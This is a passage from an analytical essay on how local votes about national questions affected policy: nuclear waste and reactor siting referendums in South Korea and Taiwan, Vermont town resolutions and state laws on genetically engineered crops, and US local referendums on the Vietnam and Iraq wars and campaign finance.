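The right to refuse was not enough by itself to produce a willing host. Huh counts ten localities that had responded by May 2004, but FNCA, a forum for nuclear cooperation among Asian governments, reported that none had completed an application by the 30 November deadline. In December the government formally separated spent fuel from the less radioactive waste and sought a site only for the latter. In March 2005 parliament put the payments into law. The host would receive the 300 billion won, about 8.5 billion won a year in fees, and the headquarters of Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state company that runs the reactors. Nuke Info Tokyo's *South Korean nuclear waste dump vote* describes this period as "one inducement after another".

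Four localities applied, and all voted on 2 November 2005. To qualify, a locality needed a turnout of at least one-third and a majority in favour, and the one with the highest yes share would win. A KHNP manager's account, *방폐장 부지 선정 및 향후계획* (전, 2006), describes this as the first time South Korea had settled a national project by residents' vote. The last column below is calculated from Huh's figures.

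| Locality | Eligible voters | Turnout | Yes share | Yes as share of all eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyeongju | 208,607 | 70.8% | 89.5% | 63% |
| Gunsan | 196,980 | 70.2% | 84.4% | 59% |
| Yeongdeok | 37,536 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 64% |
| Pohang | 374,697 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 32% |

Gyeongju won, although at least as large a share of Yeongdeok's whole electorate voted for its bid. The government had promised to follow the result, so these votes, unlike Buan's, were binding in practice.

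Buan and Gyeongju voted on very different proposals, so the change from 92 per cent against in Buan to 89.5 per cent in favour in Gyeongju does not show that opinion had shifted. Gyeongju's voters knew that spent fuel was excluded and that the payments were written into law. They also already lived near four reactors, with two more being built.

The competition also pushed up the yes vote. An early survey found 55 per cent support in Gyeongju, compared with 68 per cent in Gunsan and 62 per cent in Yeongdeok. Gyeongju's government then set aside 15 billion won for its bid and sent officials to persuade residents. Campaigners reminded residents that the city had recently lost a taekwondo park to Gunsan's province. Huh thinks the illegal and unethical practices in the campaigns were serious enough to raise the question of annulling the results. He also points out that neighbouring Ulsan, which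 he describes as closer to the site than Gyeongju itself, got no compensation.

The repository was built, which no previous method had achieved. In May 2026 the government marked the completion of its second stage, which has room for 125,000 drums of low-level waste, according to Asia Business Daily's *Safe Storage of Low-Level Radioactive Waste with Five-Layer Barriers*. But in September 2025 the city's councillors were still demanding the promised waste fees and formal support for hosting the dry storage facilities at the reactors, according to Asia Business Daily's *Gyeongju City Council Issues Statement*.

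### Samcheok and Yeongdeok

The government did not extend this right to towns chosen for reactors. Samcheok, a city on the east coast, became a designated site in 2012 after its mayor applied. In 2014 he lost to Kim Yang-ho, who had pledged to scrap the plant, by 62 per cent to 37, according to Character Media's *South Korean town to put nuclear plan to vote*. Kim asked for an official referendum, but the election authorities refused to run one, and the ministry held that choosing reactor sites was a national responsibility. Washington Examiner's *South Korean town to put nuclear plan to vote* quotes officials telling parliament that a vote would have no legal effect and that using one to overturn government policy was illegal.

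Volunteers ran Samcheok's vote on a nuclear plant on 9 October 2014. Lee (2014), in *South Korean town votes no to nuclear plant*, reported that about 85 per cent of 28,867 voters said no. Turnout was 68 per cent of the 42,488 people registered for the vote, but the city's full electoral roll had about 61,000 names, of whom 47 per cent voted and about 40 per cent voted no. Supporters of the plant boycotted the vote, so the result is good evidence of large opposition but does not show, as the Buan figures do, that most of the city's adults were opposed.

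In Yeongdeok, further down the coast, the 399 residents of three villages had agreed in 2010 to give up their land for a plant, according to The New York Times' *Bitter Debate Over Nuclear Power Simmers in Rural South Korea* (2016). The mayor refused to hold a referendum, so opponents organised their own in November 2015, with help from outside activists. Participants rejected the plant, but its supporters had little reason to vote. A locally organised poll in August 2015, cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), may be a better guide to local opinion. It found 62 per cent against the plant and 31 per cent in favour.

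Neither vote changed the government's position. A year after Samcheok's referendum, the government still treated the result as non-binding and kept to its reactor plans, according to The Diplomat's *The Repercussions of South Korea's Pro-Nuclear Energy Policy* (2015). It abandoned the reactors at both places only after Moon Jae-in won the presidency in 2017 on a promise to phase out nuclear power. Because the phase-out covered new reactors everywhere, it would have ended these plans even if the two towns had not voted. Their votes may have encouraged Moon's party to adopt the policy, but so might the Fukushima accident and the wider anti-nuclear movement, and the record offers no way to separate their effects.

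Yeongdeok has since bid to host reactors, and on 17 June 2026 KHNP chose it over Ulju, a district of Ulsan, as the candidate site for two large ones. Samcheok was not among the four places that bid for either the large reactors or a smaller one, according to The Korea Herald's *KHNP picks Yeongdeok, Gijang for new nuclear projects*. Gyeongju bid for the smaller reactor and lost.

Bidders needed their local council's consent but did not have to hold a residents' vote (이, 2026, *새 대형원전 영덕-첫 SMR 기장에 짓는다*). The government had kept the competitive format of 2005 but dropped the ballot. Instead, it polled residents and counted their acceptance towards each bidder's score. Yeongdeok scored 91.01 points to Ulju's 82.63. Almost half of that margin came from resident acceptance, for which Yeongdeok received 23.74 points and Ulju 19.63 (Kyunghyang Shinmun, *신규 대형 원전은 경북 영덕···SMR은 부산 기장에*). Yeongdeok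 remains a candidate until the minister designates the site, and construction is not due to begin until 2031.

Yeongdeok supported a waste site in 2005, opposed reactors in 2015 and scored well for accepting them in 2026. The questions and methods differed, and part of the change may be due to who was asked. But the county has been losing people for decades, and Asia Today's *신규원전 2기 부지 선정…AI 전력 수요 안정화 첫발 디뎠다* notes that a reactor brings subsidies, jobs and tax revenue. A local vote records opinion about one offer at one time, so a national government that can wait and improve the offer may get a different answer.

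### Gongliao and the Lungmen plant

In the 1980s the state-owned Taiwan Power Company chose Gongliao, a coastal district about 40 kilometres from Taipei, as the site of the island's fourth nuclear plant, Lungmen. Wei (2016), in *Recovery from “Betrayal”*, traces the local campaign from 1988, when residents formed an association after the company held a "seminar" on nuclear power that turned out to be a prize draw for televisions and refrigerators. Taiwan was just emerging from martial law under the Kuomintang (KMT), which had governed since the 1940s, and the residents found an ally in the new opposition party, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP).

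Yu Ching, a DPP politician, became head of the surrounding county with the villagers' support. He refused to issue construction permits for the plant and backed a referendum in Gongliao in 1994. Turnout was 58 per cent, and 96 per cent of those voting opposed the plant, or about 56 per cent of the electorate. The national government said the vote had no legal validity. Construction began in 1999, according to Power Magazine.

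The vote and Yu's conduct had nonetheless convinced villagers that the DPP would stop the plant once it governed. One warning sign had come in 1996, when the party secretly traded its votes on the plant to the KMT for other concessions, and activists outside parliament heard about the deal.

The DPP's Chen Shui-bian won the presidency in March 2000, and on 27 October his government halted construction. Villagers celebrated with fireworks. But the constitutional court ruled that the government should have first sought approval from parliament, which the KMT still controlled. Parliament refused, and work resumed after about a hundred days.

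The reversal badly damaged the movement. Wei counted 814 articles on anti-nuclear issues in one newspaper group in 2000, 160 in 2002 and 32 in 2010. Gongliao's association had so few active members in 2002 that it cancelled its annual meeting. Activists later rebuilt support among young people with a documentary about the village, guided walks and concerts on the beach beside the plant.

Fukushima revived the issue. More than 220,000 people marched across Taiwan in March 2013, and in April 2014 a former DPP chairman, Lin I-hsiung, went on hunger strike. That month the KMT government of President Ma Ying-jeou gave way. It sealed the completed first reactor and stopped work on the second, which was about 90 per cent complete. Taiwan had spent more than $9 billion on the plant.

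In December 2021, Taiwan voted directly on Lungmen for the first time as a whole country, deciding whether to unseal the plant and operate it. Voters rejected the proposal by 4,262,451 to 3,804,755 (Focus Taiwan, *REFERENDUMS 2021/4th Nuclear Power Plant referendum defeated*, 2021). An environmental campaigner told Taipei Times (2021) that voters were worried about earthquakes and waste, which concern the whole country as much as Gongliao.

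By then the 1994 vote had little direct role. It had no legal force, and Gongliao was no longer nearly unanimous. In a national vote on nuclear policy in 2018, the district split 2,384 to 2,347, according to election data that a supporter of nuclear power cited in Taipei Times (2018). The 2018 question was not specifically about Lungmen, and people who boycotted the 1994 vote may have voted this time, so the figures don't directly show how many people changed their minds. The local campaign mattered more than its referendum. Wei argues that activists' long work with the villagers gave them credibility when the movement revived after 2011, though she doesn't claim that it could have stopped the plant without Fukushima.

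Taiwan's last working reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed in May 2025. In a referendum that August, 74 per cent of voters supported restarting it if the authorities found it safe, but the measure failed because the yes votes came to less than 22 per cent of the electorate and the law requires 25 per cent (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*).

### Whether a governing party had adopted the demand

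Voters in Buan, Samcheok, Yeongdeok and Gongliao each rejected a national project in a local vote, and each time the national government refused to recognise the result. Their later success depended partly on whether a party that agreed with them came to power.

| Place | Had a party that later governed adopted the demand? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Buan | No, the same president stayed in office | The government withdrew after months of unrest |
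| Samcheok and Yeongdeok | Yes, as part of a national phase-out | The new government cancelled the reactors |
| Gongliao | Yes, the DPP | The new government halted the plant for about 100 days; the KMT mothballed it in 2014 |

Moon and Chen had both promised to oppose new reactors, and neither had a majority in parliament when they took office. Moon could cancel the Korean projects because they were still plans, and a state company could drop them without parliament's approval. Chen was trying to stop a plant that was already being built with money parliament had approved. A sympathetic president was therefore enough to stop the projects in South Korea but not in Taiwan, and the towns' referendums did not contribute to this difference.

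Some reversals happened without a change of government. Roh Moo-hyun's government gave up Wido and the KMT mothballed Lungmen, though neither had campaigned on doing so. In both cases, large protests had made it hard to continue. The KMT had ignored Gongliao's referendum for twenty years and acted only when opposition had spread far beyond the district.

A party can also drop the demand. Lee Jae-myung, South Korea's president since 2025, comes from Moon's party. Some people urged his government to scrap the plan for new reactors it had inherited, but it decided the country needed them, partly to supply AI data centres. A year into his term, KHNP chose Yeongdeok as a site for new reactors.

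## Vermont town votes on genetically engineered crops

Between 2000 and 2005, 85 Vermont towns and cities passed nonbinding resolutions against genetically engineered (GE) crops, plants whose DNA has been altered in a laboratory. The organisers copied the Nuclear Freeze campaign's use of town meetings, but they mainly wanted to influence the state legislature, which could regulate seeds and food on its own. Vermont later passed two labelling laws. The second led food companies to change their packaging nationwide before Congress overrode the law.

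American farmers began planting GE crops on a large scale in 1996. The most common type survives the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The federal Food and Drug Administration considered food from these crops equivalent to other food and did not require a label. Opponents said the crops had never undergone thorough independent testing, and organic farmers feared that pollen from a neighbour's field would contaminate their own.

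### What the towns asked for, and how many agreed

The model resolution for March 2002 called for mandatory labels on GE food and seeds, and for a moratorium on further planting, according to CropChoice, a farm news site. Many towns later added a third demand, that seed companies be liable for any harm their crops caused. The Institute for Social Ecology, a small radical school in Vermont, ran the campaign with other organisations, including the farmers' group Rural Vermont.

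| Town meetings | Passed | Set aside | Rejected | Total passed since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | 5 | unknown | unknown | 5 |
| 2002 | 28 | 2 | 1 | 33 |
| 2003 | 36 | 4 | 3 | 69 |
| 2004 | 8 or 9 | unknown | unknown | 78 or 79 |
| 2005 | 6 or 7 | unknown | unknown | 85 |

Most of these figures come from the campaign itself. The 2002 results are from the Institute for Social Ecology's *Vermont Towns Vote Against Biotech Foods* (2002), and subtracting that year's votes from the report's running total leaves five earlier ones. The 2003 results are from CropChoice's *36 More Vermont Towns Against Genetic Engineering* (2003), which gives the count as of 10.30 on the night of the meetings. For 2004, GE Free Vermont's *78 Vermont Towns Against GE Crops* (2004) names eight towns, while Mullins's *A Grassroots Battle over Biotech Farming* (2004) reports nine and a total of 79. The final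 figure is from *The Potentials and Pitfalls of Town Meeting Advocacy* (2010) by Ben Grosscup, who worked on the campaign as a student.

Across 2002 and 2003, 86 per cent of the towns that took up a resolution passed it (64 of 74). That is close to the Freeze's success rate in March 1982, but far fewer towns took part. Grosscup counts 246 Vermont towns with town meetings, so about two-thirds never passed a GE resolution. Volunteers brought the question to towns where they could collect signatures, so the results are a poor guide to opinion in the rest.

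A state legislator, though, could learn quite a lot from a town's vote. Vermont's House has 150 members for a population of little more than 600,000, so each represents about 4,000 people, and one town may make up much of a member's district. A member of Congress would learn much less from the same vote.

The resolutions also met organised opposition from the start, whereas the Freeze had faced little until 1983. The Vermont Farm Bureau and the state's grocers wrote to every selectboard to discourage debate. Some towns argued for an hour or more. Rochester, the only town to reject the resolution in 2002, passed one a year later.

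Eight towns in 2002 and at least nine in 2003 went further and called for a local moratorium or discouraged local planting. Deborah Markowitz, Vermont's secretary of state, said towns had no authority to impose a moratorium and could only express an opinion, according to Indymedia UK's *Movement Against Genetic Engineering Passes a Milestone* (2002). Vermont follows Dillon's Rule, which limits towns to the powers the state has granted them.

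Grosscup writes that new volunteers often mistakenly assumed the campaign wanted a local ban, as did many opponents. His allies calmed the opponents by explaining that the resolution would have no concrete effect on farmers. This probably won votes, but it also made a yes vote weaker evidence that the town would accept real restrictions on its farmers. The resolutions also combined several demands, so legislators could not tell which one voters cared about most and could start with the mildest demand.

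### The seed-labelling law of 2004

The legislature began with a seed-labeling law, which Governor Jim Douglas, a Republican, signed on 26 April 2004. The law, the first of its kind in the country, required manufacturers to label GE seeds and report their sales to the state each year. The House had approved the bill by 125 votes to 10, according to Pavolka's *Vermont Progressives Counter GMOs*.

The timing fits the idea that the town votes helped. Most of the 85 towns had voted by then, and the March 2004 round came only weeks before the bill passed. The resolutions had also asked for labels on seeds. Vermont was going against a national trend. State legislatures passed 37 measures on the subject in 2003 and 2004, and 21 of them supported the technology, according to Pew's *State Legislative and Local Activities related to Agricultural Biotechnology*.

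But the towns did not put the issue on the legislature's agenda. David Zuckerman, a state representative and organic farmer, had been promoting the legislation for more than six years, since before the first towns voted. He told Pavolka that residents had made more than 1,000 calls to legislators, over twice as many as a "hot" issue usually produces. Vermont also had many organic farmers and an unusually strong Progressive Party, to which Zuckerman belonged. Some of the callers may have become involved through the town meetings, so the effect of the calls may be partly an effect of the votes.

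The towns may well have helped build the bill's large majority in the House, but Governor Douglas signed it as part of a deal. He was not enthusiastic about the bill, but had promised to sign it in a package with changes to water pollution rules for large farms and to the law protecting farmers' right to farm. "I've lived up to my end of the bargain," he said (Allen (2004), *Vermont governor signs nation's first GMO labeling law*). He had also told Vermont Public Radio that he no longer thought the labels would burden farmers much (Kinzel (2004), *Vermont governor signs GMO bill into law*).

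### The liability bill and the veto

The next bill, the Farmer Protection Act, was much harder to pass because it exposed companies to lawsuits. On 10 March 2004, eight days after the town meetings, the Senate approved a version by 28 votes to 0, GE Free Vermont reported. But the Senate's judiciary committee had already approved the bill unanimously on 27 February, so only resolutions from earlier years could have influenced the committee.

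The bill did not become law that year. The Senate passed it again in April 2005, by 26 votes to 1, but the House rejected the Senate's version in January 2006. BIO (2006), the biotechnology industry's association, welcomed the rejection as a victory for farmers. The House later passed a compromise by 77 votes to 63, according to GMWatch's *GMO bill tough on manufacturers*. It would have let farmers sue GE seed manufacturers under nuisance law if they showed more than $3,500 in damage from contamination (Gene Watch, *Mass Movement*, 2007).

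Grosscup, who was an organiser, says the bill passed "in large part" because of the 85 town resolutions. Critics have long complained that Vermont activists overstate the effect of their resolutions (WYSU, 2026). Grosscup's claim is plausible, though, because the bill passed by only 14 votes. Comparing the votes of House members from towns with and without resolutions could test it.

Douglas vetoed the bill on 15 May 2006. He called it unnecessary and divisive, and said it would lead manufacturers to raise prices or restrict seed sales in Vermont (Insurance Journal, *Vermont Governor Vetoes Seed Manufacturers’ Liability Measure*, 2006). Many farmers who grew GE crops had come to the statehouse to oppose the bill. Grosscup recalls them saying that Monsanto, the largest GE seed company, had told them it would stop selling to them if the bill passed. An article in the Times Argus, a Vermont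 newspaper, dismissed this as a rumour (*Douglas based veto on rumored threat*, 2006).

The legislature cancelled a vote to override the veto. The bill had won 55 per cent of the votes cast in the House, and an override needed two-thirds. Douglas was re-elected that November. The coalition fell apart. Grosscup blames its strategy, which had taught people to petition the state and left them with nothing to do when the state refused.

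The veto also shows that the resolutions had settled little. Endorsing liability at a town meeting had no financial consequences, but a liability law might have raised the price of a dairy farmer's seed. *Mass Movement* describes a similar gap between opinion and action in Massachusetts, where one dairy farmer said privately that dairy farms could survive only by going organic, then publicly opposed a moratorium resolution.

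### The food-labelling law of 2014

Campaigners returned in late 2011 to demand labels on food, this time using different methods. More than 400 people attended a public hearing in 2012. The next summer, the Vermont Public Interest Research Group (VPIRG), a consumer organisation, sent canvassers to 80,000 doors and collected 30,000 signatures. In 2014 the labelling bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 2 and the House by 114 to 30, and Governor Peter Shumlin, a Democrat, signed it on 8 May. Companies had until July 2016 to comply.

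Legislators said public pressure had moved them. *A Populist Victory in Vermont on GMO Labeling* (Allen and Duesterberg, 2014), an account by two of the organisers, says some senators reported receiving more than 1,500 letters, calls and emails. The clearest case is Bobby Starr, a Democrat from a rural district on the Canadian border who chaired the Senate's agriculture committee. New Farm's *Vermont senate passes Farmer Protection Act* (2005) reports that he tried to limit the liability bill that year. He was unenthusiastic about food labels too, but told the Burlington Free Press, in *Vermont Senate votes 26-2 for GMO labeling* (2014), that the subject rose to the top of the debate at every public meeting.

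Starr heard about GE food from villagers at their annual town meetings and from children at a school assembly, according to an Atlantic article that the Genetic Literacy Project (2014) excerpted. He described conversations with constituents but did not cite the resolutions, most of which were ten years old by then.

The organisers did not credit the resolutions either. In Roseboro (2014), *"Overwhelming grassroots pressure" made GMO labeling happen in Vermont*, Zuckerman, by then a state senator, and Falko Schilling, who ran VPIRG's campaign, attributed their success to the canvass, the hearings, the coalition and help from the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. They did not mention the town votes. Allen and Duesterberg come closer to crediting them when they write that activists from the state's long fight over GE crops turned out for the new campaign. Rural Vermont had been a leading member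 of both coalitions, so some of the organisation that supported the resolutions clearly survived the collapse of 2006. The town votes probably helped the 2014 law mainly by recruiting and training these activists.

Zuckerman gave another reason for the different outcome. Farmers were less organised against the labelling bill because it did not directly restrict them. Most of the cost would fall on food manufacturers outside Vermont, who had no votes there. This weaker opposition and a new governor could explain much of the difference between the 2006 veto and the 2014 law, even if public opinion had stayed the same.

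### The lawsuit and the national labels

The Grocery Manufacturers Association and other industry groups sued in federal court. They argued that the law violated companies' freedom of speech, interfered with trade between states and conflicted with federal law. Vermont had already lost a similar case over labels for milk from cows treated with growth hormones, and legislators had heard that losing again could cost up to $8 million.

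In April 2015, Judge Christina Reiss refused to block the law before trial. She thought some of the industry's claims were likely to succeed, but the companies had not shown that enforcement would do them irreparable harm, according to Covington's *Court Allows Vermont's GMO Labeling Law to Go Into Effect* (2015). Tushnet's *District court largely upholds mandatory GE disclosures* (2015) explains that those claims concerned a separate ban on describing GE food as "natural", and that she rejected most of the challenge to the labels themselves. The state could still have lost the case later.

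As the deadline approached, Kraft, General Mills, Pepsi and Campbell's decided to label GE products nationwide, Schilling recalls in *VPIRG at 50*. GBH's *Why Vermont's GMO Labels Will Be Showing Up In Your Grocery Stores* (2018) also attributes the national labels to Vermont's law. The likely reason is cost, since a company that distributes nationally would otherwise have to print separate packages for one small state and keep them apart from the rest.

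VPIRG had hoped Vermont's law would change packaging nationwide. It had earlier campaigned successfully for labels on light bulbs containing mercury, and took that as proof that a small state could do this. Connecticut and Maine had also passed GE labelling laws, but theirs would take effect only if neighbouring states passed similar ones. Vermont's law had no such condition, so companies had to comply by a fixed date.

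This gave Vermont a different kind of leverage from the site control that Japanese towns had. The state could set conditions for food sold in its own shops, and companies found it easier to apply those conditions everywhere, even though Vermont could not stop anyone from growing or selling GE food elsewhere. This leverage depended on a binding state law. The 85 resolutions had set no conditions on sales, so they gave companies no reason to change their labels.

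### The federal law of 2016

Vermont's rule took effect on 1 July 2016, and President Obama signed a federal law cancelling it four weeks later. The new law required companies to disclose GE ingredients nationwide, but let them use a symbol or a scannable code instead of words on the package. Schilling objects that it also had no penalties for companies that failed to label and excluded many GE products. The law barred states from requiring their own labels on GE food or seed, so it also overrode the 2004 seed law.

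Industry groups had good reason to want the federal law, because a single standard meant companies no longer had to worry about what the next state would demand. In 2014 the Grocery Manufacturers Association was already arguing against a "patchwork" of state rules, as companies have since done with state AI laws. The industry had wanted disclosure to be voluntary, but a bill that would have left it so and cancelled state labelling laws passed the House of Representatives in 2015 and failed in the Senate. The industry therefore had to accept a mandatory federal rule to get rid of Vermont's.

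Whether the campaigners won depends on the point of comparison. They lost ground compared with June 2016, when large companies were starting to print disclosures in plain words on packages across the country, because the federal law allowed those companies to stop. But Vermont's law was still at risk in court at that point, and the campaigners ended up much better off than before the campaign, when no disclosure was mandatory anywhere and the federal government had opposed it for years. In the 2014 interview Schilling correctly predicted that state laws would push Congress into requiring labels nationwide, although he later called the result "a bitter letdown".

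On balance, the campaigners made a national gain that they probably would not have made without Vermont's law, though they lost the means to strengthen that gain state by state. The towns deserve much less credit. Their votes helped with the seed law and probably with the liability bill, and gave activists experience, but the law that led Congress to act came nine years after the last wave of resolutions and had its own campaign.

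The towns' most ambitious demand, the moratorium on planting, failed. By 2014 an estimated 88 per cent of the American corn crop was genetically modified. Labeling was an easier compromise for legislators and companies because it informed shoppers about the technology without limiting its use.

### Local bans in California and declarations in Europe

On 2 March 2004, the day of that year's Vermont town meetings, voters in Mendocino County, California, went further than Vermont's towns and passed a binding ban on growing GE crops, the first in the country. Tokar (2013), of the Institute for Social Ecology, notes that California's county bans followed the first wave of Vermont resolutions, but that order alone does not show that Vermont inspired them. The Mendocino result did encourage at least one Vermont organiser, Amy Shollenberger, who told Mullins that it was "a huge boost" for her own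 campaign.

Over the next few years, more than a dozen states passed laws forbidding local governments to regulate seeds or crops. California's legislature considered such a law but did not pass it, and Mendocino kept its ban. Vermont's resolutions restricted nobody, so they gave legislators elsewhere no similar reason to act. Binding measures can therefore achieve more locally, but they give opponents a stronger reason to seek pre-emption. Opponents sought it in Vermont's case too once the state had a labelling law that affected companies.

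Starting in the early 2000s, many regions and thousands of municipalities in Europe declared themselves free of GE crops. Most of these declarations came from regional and local councils rather than votes of residents. When Upper Austria tried to impose a binding ban in 2003, the European Commission refused to allow it, and the EU's highest court upheld the refusal in 2007.

In 2015 the EU began letting member states ban the growing of GE crops that it had approved as safe, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. The regions had asked for such a power, and their declarations may have made it easier for national politicians to support one. But Austria, France, Germany and several other countries had already banned approved GE crops, which put them in conflict with the Commission. The opt-out resolved that conflict, so governments would have wanted it even if no council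 had declared anything.

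## Local votes on wars, military bases and other national questions

People remember the Nuclear Freeze and Vermont's resolutions partly because something changed afterwards, so looking only at those cases would make local votes seem more effective than they usually are. Americans have also voted locally on two wars and on campaign finance, Okinawans have voted on American bases, and Scots have voted on who should run their water supply.

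### Vietnam, 1966–1968

Dearborn, a suburb of Detroit, held the first local vote on the Vietnam War in November 1966. Forty per cent of voters supported an immediate ceasefire and the withdrawal of American troops. The next autumn, peace groups in more than a dozen cities tried to put similar questions on the ballot. Only those in San Francisco and Cambridge, Massachusetts, succeeded, and only after long court battles, according to Hartman and Bonnell's *Cambridge Votes on the Vietnam War* (1968).

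Local officials often resisted holding these votes. Fifth Estate's *Highland Park Vetoes Vietnam Referendum* reported that the council in Highland Park, Michigan, voted 4 to 1 against putting the Vietnam War on the ballot. Cambridge's city solicitor ruled that the war was not city business, although the council had recently passed three resolutions supporting the war. A court overruled him, holding that residents could do by petition whatever the council could do by resolution.

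| Place | Date | Anti-war share |
|---|---|---|
| Dearborn, Michigan | November 1966 | 40% |
| San Francisco, California | November 1967 | 37% |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | November 1967 | 39% |
| Lincoln, Massachusetts, and Madison, Wisconsin | by early April 1968 | about 39–43% |
| Beverly Hills and Mill Valley, California | April 1968 | passed |
| Dearborn, second vote | November 1968 | 57% |

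The last three rows come from the political scientist Harlan Hahn. His *Dove Sentiments Among Blue-Collar Workers* (1970) gives a range of 39 to 43 per cent for the first five votes. San Francisco's result was slightly below this range, so it is approximate.

Both sides claimed victory in Cambridge, where 11,349 people voted for withdrawal and 17,742 against. Galeota (1967) reported in The Harvard Crimson that the anti-war campaign's manager called the result a "remarkable repudiation of the President's policy", while the state commander of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, said it proved that residents backed the president. The campaigners had some reason to be pleased, since they had asked for the "prompt return home" of the troops, not just for negotiations. They had expected a strong vote for withdrawal to impress Washington more than a somewhat larger vote for a milder demand.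 Harold Willens, who won California's freeze vote in 1982, made the opposite choice and softened the question.

On 31 March 1968 President Lyndon Johnson limited the bombing of North Vietnam and announced that he would not run again. The anti-war side won its first local votes a few days later, so those victories can't have influenced his change of course, though it may have influenced the voters. The communists' Tet offensive that winter and Senator Eugene McCarthy's challenge in the Democratic primaries are much better explanations for Johnson's decisions.

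A losing campaign could still have helped McCarthy by recruiting activists. In Cambridge, nearly 500 canvassers reached more than half of the city's households in four weeks. The campaign registered at least 2,000 voters, who probably elected the one council candidate who openly supported the question. Hartman and Bonnell thought it had changed few minds about the war but had left a strong organisation in the city's middle-class areas. The campaign's manager planned to work next for delegates pledged to a peace candidate. Nobody seems to have traced how many of its volunteers joined McCarthy.

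Hahn's more detailed study, *Correlates of Public Sentiments About War* (1970), compares the results with census data. Hahn found more anti-war votes in poorer neighbourhoods, although most commentators had assumed that blue-collar workers supported the war. In Madison, opposition to the war averaged 59 per cent in the poorest census tracts and 37 per cent in the richest. In San Francisco it was 43 per cent in low-income neighbourhoods and 29 per cent in high-status ones. After interviews in Dearborn, Hahn suggested that affluent voters argued about communism while working-class voters thought about young men being killed.

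These figures describe neighbourhoods, not individual voters. Madison's poorest tracts may have included many students, who could account for part of the gap. Cambridge is a partial exception, since the question won 50 to 64 per cent in university areas and mostly 22 to 35 per cent in working-class areas. Polls from the period do support Hahn, but they also mean that a politician could have learned about working-class opposition without a referendum.

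Hahn estimated that the anti-war share in each Vietnam referendum was nearly 25 per cent higher than in polls taken at the same time. Support for the nuclear freeze, by contrast, was much lower in referenda than in polls. Campaigners had picked favourable cities in both cases, so the choice of cities can't explain the difference. The Vietnam poll questions tended to be about global strategy, while the ballots were about whether to bring the soldiers home, which voters probably found easier to support.

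In 1970 the Senate voted 55 to 39 against setting a date for withdrawal from Vietnam. Congress did not cut off money for combat in Indochina until 1973, after the last American combat troops had left.

### Iraq, 2006

The anti-war side did far better in votes on the Iraq War. In April 2006, 32 Wisconsin communities voted on withdrawing American troops, and 24 voted in favour. The Nation's *Wisconsin Towns Vote for Withdrawal* gives the combined count as 40,043 to 25,641 for withdrawal, or 61 per cent. The village of Luxemburg, which had backed President George W. Bush by 701 votes to 431 in 2004, voted for immediate withdrawal.

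Supporters of the war dismissed such results as the opinion of liberal college towns. Madison voted 68 per cent yes, with about 24,300 votes cast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wisconsin Votes for Troop Pullout*. Without Madison, the vote in the remaining 31 places was still about 57 per cent for withdrawal. The lead organiser, Steve Burns, said in Fox News' *Wisconsin Towns Vote on Resolutions to Pull Troops From Iraq* that campaigners "didn't sort of cherry-pick" the places, and pointed out that 22 of the 32 were in counties Bush had won. But a liberal town can easily be in a conservative county. Each place also needed residents willing to collect signatures against the war, so the sample was not random, though it was better than most campaigns produce.

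The campaign spread to two more states by the midterm elections of November 2006.

| State and date | Questions | Passed | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, April | 32 | 24 | 61% yes overall |
| Wisconsin, November | 10 | 10 | about two to one |
| Illinois, November | 10 or 11 | all | 71% yes overall |
| Massachusetts, November | 36 | 36 | mostly about two to one |

The November margins come from *Voting to Bring the Troops Home* by Baldwin, who was himself an activist. He counts ten places in Illinois, while The Nation's *Hundreds of Communities Vote for Rapid Withdrawal* counts 11. If the higher figure is right, withdrawal won 81 of 89 contests. According to The Nation's *We Voted for Peace*, the 36 Massachusetts contests were in legislative districts covering 139 communities, so newspapers could report far more places than there were separate questions. City of Somerville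 records show that each question was an instruction to a state representative.

Organisers told the Associated Press before the vote that they expected only to make public feeling clear, not to reverse policy (Associated Press' *Anti-war referendums on ballots* (2006)). National exit polls on the same day showed 55 per cent of voters in favour of withdrawal and 37 per cent against, and Democrats took control of both houses of Congress. The polls and the election results each gave legislators much more evidence of the country's mood than the referendums did, so any separate effect of the referendums is very hard to find.

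One possible case is Timothy Johnson, a Republican congressman who supported the war and whose district included Champaign and Urbana, Illinois. Both cities voted for withdrawal, as did many of his supporters. In his victory speech he admitted that Iraq was a "quagmire" and said Americans would not tolerate two more years of war. But he spoke on election night, before anyone could have analysed the referendum by precinct, and he could have reached the same conclusion from his party's losses.

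Bush instead announced on 10 January 2007, two months after the votes, that he was sending more than 20,000 additional troops (PBS's *President Bush Outlines New Strategy for Iraq* (2007)). Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, had already ruled out cutting off funding, which could have forced him to stop, saying "We can't cut off money to troops in the field."

In April 2007 Congress instead tried to set a withdrawal date, passing a $124.2 billion spending bill that required troops to begin leaving Iraq by 1 October (MPR News, *Senate passes bill to pull troops out of Iraq*, 2007). The House vote was 218 to 208. Bush vetoed the bill, objecting in his message to an "arbitrary date" (Congressional Record). The House then voted 222 to 203 to override him, 62 votes short of the two-thirds it needed (Lawrence Journal-World, *Veto survives House challenge*). In late May Congress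 funded the war without a withdrawal date.

The date for withdrawal came from a late 2008 agreement between the Bush administration and Iraq, which required all American forces to leave by 31 December 2011, according to John Isaacs's analysis for an arms control group. Iraq's government had insisted on a date, and violence had fallen since 2007. Local votes continued that November with a San Francisco measure that attracted less attention than one to rename a sewage plant after Bush. The city voted 60 to 40 for its representatives to oppose further war funding except for withdrawal, Common Dreams (2008) reported.

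Voters sometimes reject the foreign policy measures that activists put to them. In 1988 Berkeley and San Francisco rejected measures critical of Israel by large margins, and Newton, Massachusetts, voted 10,035 to 4,597 against one calling for a Palestinian state. Only Cambridge passed its measure, according to JTA's *Anti-Israel Measures Are Defeated in California, Pass in Cambridge*. American policy did not change in the direction the campaigners wanted.

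### Campaign money after Citizens United

In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that the government may not limit what corporations and unions spend on political messages independently of candidates. Opponents wanted a constitutional amendment to reverse the ruling. Like the freeze campaigners, they began with local and state votes, including votes at dozens of Vermont town meetings in March 2012.

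Ballot measures calling for a constitutional amendment on campaign spending nearly always passed. About three-quarters of voters in Montana and Colorado supported one in November 2012, as did about 63 per cent in Washington and 53 per cent in California in 2016. Hundreds of localities and about twenty states have now called for an amendment, though mostly through council and legislative resolutions rather than popular votes.

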